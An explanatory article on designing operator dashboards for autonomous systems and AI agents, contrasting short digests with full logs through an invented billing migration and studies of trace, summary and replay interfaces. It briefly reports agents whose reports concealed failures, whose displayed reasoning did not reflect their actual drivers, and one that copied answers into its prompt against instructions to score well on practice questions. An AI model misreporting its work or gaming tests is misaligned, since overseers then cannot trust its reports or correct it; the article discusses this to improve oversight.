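# Operator dashboards for autonomous systems: short summaries first, evidence on demand

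## What an operator needs to know about an autonomous system

An operator dashboard is a screen for supervising a system that does most of its work without help. The operator is responsible for the system and steps in when it goes wrong. Operators include a technician in a power plant's control room, someone in charge of a drone, and someone who leaves an AI agent to work on a long job overnight. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions with software tools, with little or no human input between them. Such systems can record far more than a person can read. One solution is to show a short summary at the top of the screen, with the evidence for each statement underneath for the operator to open on demand.

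*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "operator" in a nearly opposite sense, for a user at the first level of autonomy, who still does much of the deciding and planning.

Engineers call the dashboard operator's job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. Usually, a computer runs the control loop by itself, repeatedly reading its sensors and acting on the readings, while a person sets the starting conditions, watches and occasionally makes adjustments. Their examples include power plants and modern aircraft. An AI agent fits the definition fairly well, since it issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command.

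The idea has roots in remote control, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed for undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In space, signals are delayed, so an operator steering a machine on the Moon has to move, wait and look before moving again. Sheridan's chapter *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, from the late 1980s, describes avoiding this by giving the remote machine a goal and letting it handle the details. The operator sends goals, constraints, plans and contingencies. The machine reports its accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and sends raw sensor data on request. This is already a layered screen in outline, with difficulties next to accomplishments in the top layer.

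In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) examined how well a five-stage version (plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn) fits people who supervise AI coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own tasks with their usual agents for about 40 minutes, then had each developer draw a diagram of how they supervise.

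Two of the resulting stages matter for a dashboard. In the Wait stage, developers left the agent running and turned to something else, such as a second agent or YouTube. In the Review stage, they inspected finished work, which Sheridan had counted as part of monitoring. Park and colleagues coded a sample of 30 Reddit threads about software development with agents and marked 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring. Those counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time, and a 40-minute session does not represent an overnight run well. But Sheridan's scheme has no stage for a supervisor who has stopped watching, and a person who comes back has to catch up before doing anything else.

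### An overnight migration

In an invented example, a company wants to move 48,000 billing records to a new database, and an agent copies them overnight. By morning it has copied 47,788 records and skipped 212. Of the records it copied, 1,300 had no currency in the old database, and the agent entered US dollars for all of them. One check failed, but it passed after the agent retried the step. The run has cost $38 against a limit of $60.

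The only remaining action is to switch live traffic to the new database, which will then handle real invoices and payments. The agent needs the operator's permission to do this, so it has sent an approval request and is waiting. Until the switch, the operator can roll everything back using a snapshot, a saved copy of the system from before the run. The record of the night's actions has 620 entries.

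The currency is the main concern. If some of those 1,300 customers pay in yen, a bill for 9,000 yen becomes a bill for 9,000 dollars. Nobody had told the agent what to do with a blank currency field, so it filled in dollars. A developer in the study by Park and colleagues described the same problem in code. He said a plan cannot hold all of his intent, so the agent guesses some of the rest, and he finds the guesses only at review. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites similar findings on charts made by language models. Where users left design choices open, the models made consequential choices that the users did not notice.

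### Situation awareness and the four questions

The operator arrives in the morning without situation awareness. *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides it into three levels, and most later work uses this account. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, such as the figure of 1,300. Comprehension is understanding what they mean for the job, in this case that some customers may get a wildly wrong bill. Projection is seeing what will probably happen next, here that wrong bills will go out once the new database is live, when the snapshot no longer helps. An operator can easily have the first level without the second, by reading "1,300 records: currency set to USD" and taking it for routine tidying.

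Awareness alone does not change anything, and a supervisor also has to intervene. Put the two together and the operator needs a screen that settles four questions:

1. What is the state? The copying is over, 212 records are missing from the new database, and the agent is waiting. It has spent $38 of $60.
2. What comes next? The switch of live traffic, as soon as the operator approves it.
3. What has happened? The agent skipped 212 records, entered dollars for 1,300 others, and got one check to pass on a second attempt.
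4. What can I do about it? Approve the switch, refuse it, send the agent back to correct the records, or restore the snapshot. The last option disappears at the switch.

The question about the state covers perception and comprehension, and the question about what comes next covers projection. An operator also needs to know what the system did, because its present state doesn't always reveal this. Suppose a second run in which the old database had listed dollars for those 1,300 records all along. The new database would be identical, and only the history would show whether the system had copied the entries correctly or guessed them. An operator who hadn't watched the run overnight would need to get that history from the screen.

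The question about what the operator can do comes from supervisory control. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), effective supervision requires a usable mental picture of the system's current state, likely next actions and performance boundaries, along with situation awareness, the authority to intervene and enough time to act before harm unfolds. The need for time is easy to overlook, but an operator who understands the currency problem five minutes after approving the switch is too late for the snapshot.

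Performance boundaries fit the four questions least well. An operator's general knowledge of this agent, such as its tendency to fill blanks by guessing, comes mostly from the operator's training or from earlier runs. A dashboard can help by making each guess visible, but it cannot supply all of that knowledge.

Returning operators may also have a weak grasp of the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision needs. They say people lose track of the situation as they shift from doing the work to receiving reports about it, yet must still engage deeply at a few critical moments. Their position paper draws on older automation research and some early studies of AI users, so the size of the effect for agents is still unknown. If they are roughly right, a dashboard has to rebuild the operator's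 understanding of the job from very little, and a list of overnight changes will not be enough.

### Four records of the same event

The 620 entries are the log, but people often use "log" to mean several things. Four kinds of record can describe the same moment, and they differ in who writes them and what they leave out. The table uses the failed check as its example, with some invented detail about the cause.

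| Record | Who produces it | What it holds about the failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The software around the agent | Three entries: a count check on one batch fails, the agent copies the batch again, the check passes |
| Trace | The interface, from logged actions and the agent's own commentary | The same three actions, plus a remark by the agent that a dropped connection probably caused the mismatch |
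| Self-report | The agent | "Migration complete. All checks pass." |
| Digest | The agent, another model, fixed rules or a person | "One check failed and passed after a retry." |

The self-report in the table is true, since all checks do pass, but it gives the operator no sign that anything went wrong. That omission is harmless for a dropped connection, but it would not be if the retry had hidden a deeper fault. Mitchell and colleagues cite worse cases. In some research, agents produced reports that concealed failures, and in other research, the reasoning an agent displayed did not reflect what drove its actions.

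That second finding is a problem for traces. A trace shows the agent's remark about the dropped connection right next to the logged actions, often in the same typeface, though only the actions come from a source outside the agent. The log avoids this problem but contains no reasons. For the 1,300 records, it may hold only the command that writes "USD" wherever the currency is blank, and a reader can't tell from that command that no one had approved the rule. The word "assume" might appear only in the agent's commentary, so an operator who distrusts commentary and reads only the log could miss the guess too.

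A digest is a short account of a period of activity, and it is the only one of the four meant for a reader who was away. Without it, an overseer would have to follow everything Mitchell and colleagues list, including the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools and their inputs, its plans, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces, all of which arrives faster than a person can review it. How far to trust a digest depends on how it was produced. If the agent wrote it, it can have every weakness of a self-report. A digest generated by fixed rules will count the skipped records correctly, but it will mention that the agent guessed a currency only if someone wrote a rule for that.

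### Hiding controls and hiding information

The layered screen uses a method from interface design called progressive disclosure, which shows the most important information first and the rest when the user asks for it. Nielsen's July 2026 article *Progressive Disclosure* defines the method in terms of options rather than information, with only the most important options on the first display and the specialized ones on a secondary display. His example is a phone camera that opens with shutter, zoom and flash and keeps enthusiast settings in a "Pro" mode.

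Nielsen describes the classic evidence, a 1984 study by John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM. They blocked the advanced functions of a commercial word processor for new users. A beginner who chose a blocked menu item got a polite message that the function was not available. Beginners on this "training wheels" version learned to type a basic letter faster and scored better on a comprehension test afterwards than a control group with the full program. The control group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the training-wheels version prevented. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers report more efficient learning in two experiments, one on learning by doing and one on learning by the book.

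In *The Eyes Have It*, Shneiderman (1996) offers a rule for presenting information: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." He prints it once for each project in which he rediscovered it. The rule comes from design experience, and he calls it only a starting point. He also asks designers to keep a history of the user's actions, for undo and replay, and complains that most prototypes failed to.

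Nielsen's article applies the pattern to agents that run for hours or days, and gives design rules and a 30-second test for returning users. The top layer shows the outcome and any critical action awaiting approval. The full step-by-step record is one click below, and Nielsen calls this activity log "the Advanced Settings drawer of agentic AI."

The 1984 study does not support that analogy. In their training-wheels version, Carroll and Carrithers switched off advanced functions rather than moving them one click away, so users could not pick them by mistake. Catrambone and Carroll (1987), in *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*, accurately call the result a reduced functionality system. A log entry records something that has already happened, so if the dashboard hides the entry about the currency, the 1,300 records are still in dollars. The 1984 study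 also measured how well beginners learned a program, not whether a supervisor would catch a fault in a running system.

People also search for hidden controls and hidden facts differently. Someone who wants a footnote will hunt through menus for the command, while an operator who needs the currency entry has no reason to suspect that it exists. Shneiderman's rule comes closer to the operator's situation, but his overview covers the entire collection and the user does the filtering. A digest is already filtered when the operator sees it, and nothing on the screen shows that an item was left out.

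Nielsen sees part of this danger. He warns that hiding a convenience adds a click, but hiding an alarm can lead to an incident, so he wants risks and other information critical to a decision on the first layer without exception. That is sound advice for anyone who can tell which facts are critical. He also points out that no designer can place every item by hand on a week-long run, so the agent decides what to surface. In the billing case, the agent that entered the dollars would decide whether to mention them.

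## Full logs against short digests in experiments

The overnight migration produced a log of 620 entries. An operator who spends 15 seconds reading each entry and deciding whether it matters needs 2 hours 35 minutes to review the log. A 120-word digest takes 30 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the operator then opens ten of the log entries, at 15 seconds each, the whole review takes three minutes.

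Those speeds are assumptions, and operators don't read logs that steadily. An operator who skims at two seconds an entry finishes in about 21 minutes. The digest saves a lot of time either way, so the important question is how many more errors operators miss when they rely on it.

Reading the digest instead of the log is worthwhile as long as the expected extra loss from missed errors stays below the value of the time saved. That loss is Δp × L, where L is the cost of a missed error and Δp is the increase in the chance that one gets through. Suppose the operator's time costs $60 an hour, so that skipping the log saves about $155. If a missed error would send out the wrong bills and cost the company $20,000, the digest is worth using only while Δp is below about 0.8 of a percentage point. If the worst outcome is a $200 rerun, the limit rises to about 77 points.

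None of the experiments below could detect a difference of 0.8 points. The best-controlled test of error detection with an AI agent collected 24 judgments of wrong answers per interface, so each judgment moves the result by four points. Detecting smaller differences would require a much larger sample. Small experiments can still reveal large effects and the kinds of error people miss. The experiments below also don't quite match the overnight case, because none compared a raw log with a short digest for an operator who had been away for hours.

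### What people miss in a full trace

Magentic-UI is a research interface for an agent that works in a web browser. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and regular screenshots, so it is a trace with some summarizing built in. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) begins with observations of 12 people using it. All were employees of a large technology company who knew about agents but had not used this one, and they ran three tasks at once.

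One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant into an online cart. Leaving out runs that hit the time limit or a technical fault, one of nine attempts ended with the wrong result. Another task was to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and five of ten attempts got the wrong result. The last was to work out how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes, and ten of twelve attempts got the wrong result.

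The agent's usual error on the aquarium task resembles the one in the billing migration. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. Only two participants noticed this, one after a prompt from the system and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

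The pizza error, by contrast, came from a mistake in the trace itself, so closer reading would not have helped. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

Four of the twelve participants mostly checked the final result and paid little attention to the trace. Another four looked further only when something in the output seemed unlikely or incorrect, and an estimated ticket price would not prompt that check because it looks plausible. One participant noticed that the agent had left the official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted the answer anyway. Nine complained that the text, screenshots or plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to a meaningful step.

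This first study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether readers of a digest would have done better or worse. Its error counts also combine the agent's failures with the participants' failures to correct them. But it is good evidence against treating the full trace as the safe option, because participants had all of it, including screenshots, and still missed important guesses the agent had made.

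### A replay and a list of changes

Another way to show an operator everything is to replay the missed period. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, tested this against a written list of changes in a simulation of naval air warfare. Thirty-five participants, recruited from the general public, watched a map of about 50 aircraft moving around their own ship and reported any significant change, such as an unknown aircraft crossing a range ring on its way in, suddenly losing altitude, or turning toward the ship. Each participant worked through three 15-minute scenarios with an average of 36 such changes. The screen went blank without warning five times per scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

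The researchers gave each participant one of five displays:

- The map alone, with a panel of data on whichever aircraft the participant selected.
- The map with a replay button, which jumped back to the start of the last interruption and ran forward at 20 times normal speed.
- The same replay, with red markers appearing on aircraft as they changed.
- The red markers on the live map, without a replay.
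- A table that logged the time of each change, the aircraft's number and a short description. Clicking a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

Participants with the table reported changes 57% faster than those with the map alone, and they missed none. Not counting the time when the screen was blank, participants took 10 seconds with the table, 23 seconds with the map alone and 32 seconds with the plain replay to report a change that had happened during an interruption. Those with the plain replay reported only half of the changes. In an analysis that separated easy changes from hard ones, participants were slower with the plain replay than with any other display, including the one with no aid.

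People using the markers without a replay missed few changes but reported the wrong kind of change more often than any other group. They could see which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. An operator who sees a badge with "212 items need attention" is in much the same position. The table worked because each row described the change.

This experiment shows the clearest advantage for a short account over a complete one of any discussed here, but it also tested about the easiest case for a short account. The researchers had decided in advance which changes counted as significant, and the software caught every one. Participants with the table needed only about a second to report a change that happened while they were watching, which suggests that they were mostly copying it from the table. St. John and colleagues acknowledge that automatic detection can raise problems of reliability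 and trust, but they did not test a table that left something out, which is the failure an operator with an agent-written digest has most reason to worry about.

### Written summaries in intensive care

In a neonatal intensive care unit, software continuously records a baby's heart rate, temperatures, oxygen levels and blood pressure, which staff usually see as line graphs. Staff have to turn this dense record into a decision, which is closer to the operator's job than spotting aircraft is. In 2005, Law and colleagues tried replacing the graphs with written summaries. *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) describes their experiment, in which 40 doctors and nurses saw records from real former patients and chose from 18 possible actions. Half the cases appeared as graphs and half as text written by two human experts. The staff chose more of the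 appropriate actions when they read text, and they took about the same time with both. Most nevertheless said they preferred the graphs.

Van der Meulen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 35 staff and added computer-generated summaries. They used 24 new cases, each covering about 45 minutes, and every participant saw eight as graphs, eight as human-written text and eight as computer-generated text. The score for a case was the proportion of appropriate actions that the person chose minus the proportion of inappropriate ones, so a perfect score was 1. Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35.

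The average was 0.39 with human text, 0.34 with computer text and 0.33 with graphs. The overall difference among the three formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). Human text scored higher than graphs in a direct comparison (p < 0.05), and higher than both other formats in an analysis that treated the 24 cases, rather than the staff, as the sample. Its 0.06 advantage over graphs is modest but consistent with the earlier experiment, and the participants were professionals working with real data.

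The design may have favored the human text, because the three clinicians who wrote it also decided which actions were appropriate. They had instructions to describe and not interpret, and a computer scientist read the drafts and recommended edits wherever he saw clinical interpretation. But the clinicians still had to choose which changes to mention, and they may have favored those that pointed to the actions they had in mind.

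Text did not help staff act faster than graphs did. They took an average of 73 seconds to choose their first appropriate action with graphs, 77 with human-written text and 79 with computer-generated text, differences well within chance. The human-written summaries did improve their judgment, but experts needed considerable time and effort to write them, which is why the researchers wanted a computer to do it.

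The computer's summaries did no better than the graphs. Van der Meulen and colleagues note that the human texts were more coherent than the computer's, tended to group related measurements together, and were usually longer. In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues (2008) trace many of the program's problems to weak narrative. If that explanation is right, a team that judges its digests mainly by word count is optimizing the wrong thing. For the billing migration, "1,300 records: currency set to USD" is very short, but a sentence that also mentions the guess and the bills it will affect connects the facts and takes only a few more seconds to read.

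### Summaries of an agent's run

After the first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways to summarize a run of Magentic-UI. All three linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted.

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in sequence.
- The Citation summary was a short paragraph giving the answer, the justification and an outline of the process, with underlined phrases to click.
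- The Specification set the process aside. It gave a checklist of requirements that a correct answer had to meet, then a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as a museum membership that covers no guests.

Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study, imagined returning to finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. Each summary came with three tasks, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer, and participants could consult the full trace throughout. The researchers made the summaries by hand.

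When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the Flowchart (9 of 23 judgments), 52% with the Citation summary (12 of 23) and 65% with the Specification (15 of 23). They rarely rejected a right answer with any of the three.

The ranking is weak evidence. Each summary had its own set of tasks, so the errors in the Specification's set may simply have been easier to see. Scoring also varied, because participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers in the Citation set but for only one of the two in each of the other sets. People also spent longest with the Specification, averaging 542 seconds on wrong answers, against 427 with the Flowchart and 294 with the Citation summary. They went back to the full trace eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and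 twice with the Citation summary. Some of the Specification's advantage may come from sending people back to the full trace.

Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Six of them accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and one of these wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. This is a particular risk with any summary organized by steps. A flowchart of the billing migration would show a sensible plan of exporting the records, filling in missing fields, loading the records and checking the counts, even though one of those steps contains the error.

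The Specification would have a line for that error because it lists assumptions, including those about currency. Six participants praised this part of the design, and two used it to find errors. Others found that the Specification separated the answer from its context, and one said they had to check the whole trace.

#### The controlled test

For the third study, the researchers combined these ideas into a new interface, which added requirements, assumptions, highlights and a short summary to the trace, and tested it against the trace alone. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking one took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.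 They could use a browser.

The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Trace alone | New interface | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
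| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

All but one of the intervals include zero, and the exception only narrowly excludes it. With the new interface, people saved an average of 41 seconds per error caught and 12 seconds over all the answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people found errors faster, but the interval for that saving includes zero, so there may have been no saving.

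The small gain in accuracy is also less encouraging than it looks. The paper does not report how many wrong answers people caught with each interface, but the number can be calculated from the published averages. People made 48 judgments with each interface, 24 of them on wrong answers. An accuracy of 73% with the trace alone means 35 correct judgments, and 77% with the new interface means 37.

With the trace alone, some people rejected answers that were right. Their confidence averaged 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is what two ratings of 1 and 2 produce, so there were two such mistakes. Nobody made that mistake with the new interface. People therefore accepted 22 right answers with the trace and all 24 with the new interface. Subtracting these from the total number of correct judgments for each interface leaves 13 wrong answers caught in both cases. These counts reproduce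 the published overall averages for time and confidence with both interfaces, so the inference looks solid.

So people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the entire improvement came from rejecting fewer good ones. The samples are too small to show that the interfaces are equally good at catching errors. Even if each judgment were independent, a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction would fit the data. But the results give an operator whose main concern is catching errors no evidence that the added layer helped.

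Two things may have limited how well the interface worked. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly stated there that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. This is realistic, since an automatic summary would often repeat the same mistake. Participants also tended to check the easy parts. Nine of the twelve checked items such as calculations, while errors elsewhere in the process went unnoticed.

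Free use of a browser may also have narrowed the gap, because many participants redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, so in ordinary use, people using either interface might catch fewer than 13 in 24. Nobody knows which interface's catch rate would fall more.

### Looking up a fact and noticing an error

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report a much more favorable result for a redesigned interface in *AgentGUI*. AgentGUI is an open-source dashboard for running several agents at once. It shows each run in separate views, including a feed of events, a timeline, the terminal output and the files the agent wrote. The researchers compared it with the standard dashboard for Hermes, an open-source agent.

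Eight participants each studied one recorded run in each interface and answered 14 or 15 questions about it. The questions covered what the agent did overall, how it divided its time, what files it produced, what terminal commands it ran and how it dealt with faults. The runs lasted between 19 and 40 minutes. In one task the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it tried to improve a prompt for medical questions.

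With AgentGUI, participants took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the standard dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.023 for time and 0.031 for accuracy), although one score of 50% on the standard dashboard contributed to the accuracy gap. The time saving was clearest for questions about files (74 seconds) and about the use of time (59 seconds).

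The significance test assumes that the interfaces made no difference, so each of the eight people's two results could equally well have been swapped. This gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns. A p-value of 0.023 corresponds to 6 of the 256 patterns having a gap at least as large as the observed one. For the questions about time use, the p-value was 0.008, or 2 in 256, which is the lowest possible and occurs only when all eight people were faster with the same interface.

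The result is convincing for what it measures, but it isn't evidence about digests, because both interfaces contained the same kinds of information and AgentGUI arranged it differently. Participants also had a specific question to answer and guidance on where to look, so the result isn't evidence about catching errors. An operator who comes back to the billing migration has neither, and the hard part is thinking to ask "Did the agent fill in any missing currencies?"

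The recorded runs could have supported a harder test. In one of them, the agent copied answers to its practice questions into the final prompt, against its instructions. It scored 100% on the practice set and 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues could have shown people that run without asking any questions and counted how many noticed the copying. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that better organization helps people find a fact they are already looking for. That is useful to an operator who sees something suspicious on the first screen and wants to investigate.

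### Confidence and preference

People cannot check everything, so on a layered screen they have to decide when to open the evidence. They will mostly open it when they feel unsure, which is why the confidence ratings in the controlled test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are important.

Participants who had only the trace reported an average confidence of 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so the difference disappeared. An operator who felt equally confident in right and wrong results would have no reason to check the wrong ones more closely.

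The comparison rests on 11 missed errors per interface, and one participant could contribute more than one of them, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The researchers say the likely cause is the column of green check marks. One participant found that each of the steps, requirements and assumptions made sense, and concluded that the results were correct. Another complained that a check mark always seems completely certain. Both reactions are good reasons to be careful about check marks that record only the agent's own assessment of its work.

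Users' preferences are also a poor guide to which design works best. In the naval simulation by St. John and colleagues, participants with the plain replay used it about 30 times per scenario, and their use did not fall with experience, although people with no aid reported changes faster. The hospital staff who chose better actions with text mostly preferred graphs. In the study of three summaries, participants on average ranked the full Magentic-UI interface last for overall preference. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, it came first, mainly because of its detail.

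People's opinions of a detailed display can also change once they use it. Springer and Whittaker (2020) ran four studies with software that analyzes emotions, some versions of which explained how it reached its results. Users said they expected the more transparent version to perform better, but no longer said so after using it. In an earlier preprint, Springer and Whittaker suggest that piecemeal explanations distracted people and disrupted the rules of thumb they had formed about the system. In the later studies, transparency helped people while they were still learning how the software worked, but it could also lower their opinion of its accuracy by exposing its errors.

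From this they argue for progressive disclosure. Their reasoning calls for some caution when applied to operator dashboards, because they count hiding potential errors as one benefit of starting with simple feedback. That may be sensible for a person getting to know a consumer product, but an operator whose opinion of the system falls after seeing its errors has learned something true and may need to act on it. Progressive disclosure serves a different goal in each case, and a study that measures how accurate people think a system is can't show whether they would catch its mistakes.

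### The experiments side by side

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study, 12 people | Full trace, no comparison group | Error detection | Wrong outcomes in 1 of 9, 5 of 10 and 10 of 12 attempts; 3 of 6 people noticed an estimated price |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study, 12 people | Flowchart, Citation and Specification summaries | Error detection | 39%, 52% and 65% correct on wrong answers, with different tasks for each summary |
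| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study, 12 people | Trace alone against trace with requirements and assumptions | Error detection, speed, confidence | 73% against 77% correct overall; 13 of 24 errors caught with each (arithmetic); 233 against 221 seconds; higher confidence when people missed an error |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8 people | Standard dashboard against AgentGUI, with the same kinds of information | Lookup, speed | 80% against 93% correct; 145 against 90 seconds per question |
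| St. John and colleagues, 35 people | Map alone, two replays, markers and a list of changes | Change detection, speed | List 57% faster than map alone, with no misses; plain replay slower than no aid |
| Law and colleagues, 40 staff | Graphs against human summaries | Choice of action, speed | More appropriate actions with text; no difference in speed |
| van der Meulen and colleagues, 35 staff | Graphs, human summaries and computer summaries | Choice of action, speed | Scores of 0.33, 0.39 and 0.34; 73, 77 and 79 seconds |
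| Springer and Whittaker, four studies | More and less transparent versions of emotion software | Users' opinion of accuracy, use of explanations | Users expected more from the transparent version, then changed their minds |

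## Choosing what goes on the first screen

In 30 seconds, an operator reading at 240 words a minute gets through about 120 words. The billing migration left 620 log entries, so nearly everything from the night has to go below the first screen. A team can decide what stays on it by starting from the operator's decisions:

1. List every decision the operator might make on returning, including leaving the system alone.
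2. For each decision, list the facts that would change it.
3. Put those facts on the first screen and everything else one step below.

For the migration, the lists might look like this:

| Decision | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|
| Approve the switch | The agent guessed 1,300 currencies. 212 records are missing. After the switch, real bills go out from the new database. |
| Send the agent back to correct the records | $22 of the budget is left. The right currencies may be in another place, such as old invoices. |
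| Restore the snapshot | The snapshot stops being useful at the switch. |
| Leave everything as it is | The agent is waiting, and the old database is still handling live traffic. |

Most of the night's events are left off the first screen. The order and duration of the batches would not change any of the four decisions. The failed check is harder to place because the retry might have hidden a deeper fault, so it gets one short line at the top, with its details below.

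Facts that support approval, such as the number of records copied, are the easiest to list. A better way to choose facts for the first screen is to imagine that the operator approved the switch and regretted it, then ask what they would have needed to know beforehand.

The procedure fails when designers leave a decision off the list because they think the operator will never face it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes a case from aviation. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The company presumed the program was fail-safe and would never need a pilot's intervention. Pilots had no way to see that it was active, and the flight crew manual did not mention it. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS and the pilots tried to counteract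 it. Early in the design, Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure.

Hidden automation is often fine. Skraaning and colleagues point to electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car without telling the driver and saves thousands of lives a year. But a team's confidence in an automated part isn't enough to decide whether it can stay hidden. For each part, including those that supposedly cannot fail, the team should ask what the operator would have to do if it went wrong, and add that decision to the list.

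### Frequency and consequence

As a general rule, Nielsen instead recommends splitting features by how often people use them, based on usage data, field studies and support logs, so that users can finish about 80% of their tasks without opening the second level. This works well for controls, because someone who restarts a run every day should not have to hunt for the button.

Nielsen's exception for information critical to a decision determines most of what belongs on an operator's first screen. In one of his examples, a car's dashboard shows the speed, the fuel level and a handful of warning lights, while a port under the steering column gives a mechanic more than 100 readouts. Drivers check their speed constantly, but many will never see the oil pressure light come on. Splitting the information by frequency of use would move that light under the steering column, but it belongs on the dashboard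 because a driver who misses it can wreck the engine.

The same point holds for agents, as a rough calculation shows. The expected loss from putting a condition one step below the first screen is p × m × L, where p is the chance that the condition occurs in a given run, m is the chance that the operator then fails to look for it, and L is the cost of missing it. Suppose a guess as serious as the one about currency happens in one run in 100 and costs $20,000, while a fault that forces a $200 rerun happens in one run in five. If operators miss half of what is below the first screen, hiding the guess costs $100 a run and hiding the fault costs $20. Showing the guess on the first screen therefore saves five times as much, even though the guess is 20 times rarer.

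By comparison, a 20-word line takes five seconds to read, which costs about eight cents at $60 an hour. Both conditions are easily worth showing at that cost. The ranking starts to matter when the lines together take more than 30 seconds to read.

Usage data is a poor source for m because it counts only what people opened. If nobody opens the list of the agent's assumptions, the data will rank it last, whether the list is useless or operators don't know they need it. Letting operators choose what to see doesn't seem to solve this. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but no more accurately when they could choose the level of transparency than when it was fixed. Evidence on demand is still useful to operators who already have a doubt, but the default screen has to show the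 information that would prompt one.

Keeping the list short matters more for facts than for controls. Nielsen relies on Hick's law, under which the time to choose among n equally likely options grows with log₂(n + 1). Cutting a menu from 30 options to three reduces the decision from about five bits to two. But an operator has to read every problem on a list, so reading 30 takes about ten times as long as reading three.

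A rare condition needs a line on the screen even when it hasn't occurred. If a line about guessed values appears only after the agent guesses, its absence could mean that the agent guessed nothing or that no software checked. A permanent line reading "Values filled in without instructions: none found" takes seven words and removes the doubt, provided it changes to "not checked" when the check doesn't run.

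### The current state

Six fields cover the state of most long runs. The times here are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | In the billing migration |
|---|---|
| Goal | Move all 48,000 billing records to the new database |
| Phase | Copying finished, switch not started |
| Progress | 47,788 of 48,000 records copied |
| Last update | 3:40 a.m., when the agent asked for approval |
| Spending | $38 of $60 |
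| Blocked or waiting | Waiting for the operator since 3:40 a.m. |

The goal should be in the operator's own words. If the agent restates it, the agent can drop a condition such as "keep each customer's currency", and an operator who has been away all night may not remember setting that condition.

The first screen should show progress in units that are meaningful for the job. Nielsen's example is an agent that reads research papers, where "rejected the initial hypothesis after the first 50 papers" is a better report than "downloaded paper 245." In the migration, the number of records copied is more informative than the number of commands run. A percentage alone is not enough, because "99.6% copied" could mean either that the agent is still copying the last 212 records or that it has stopped trying to copy them.

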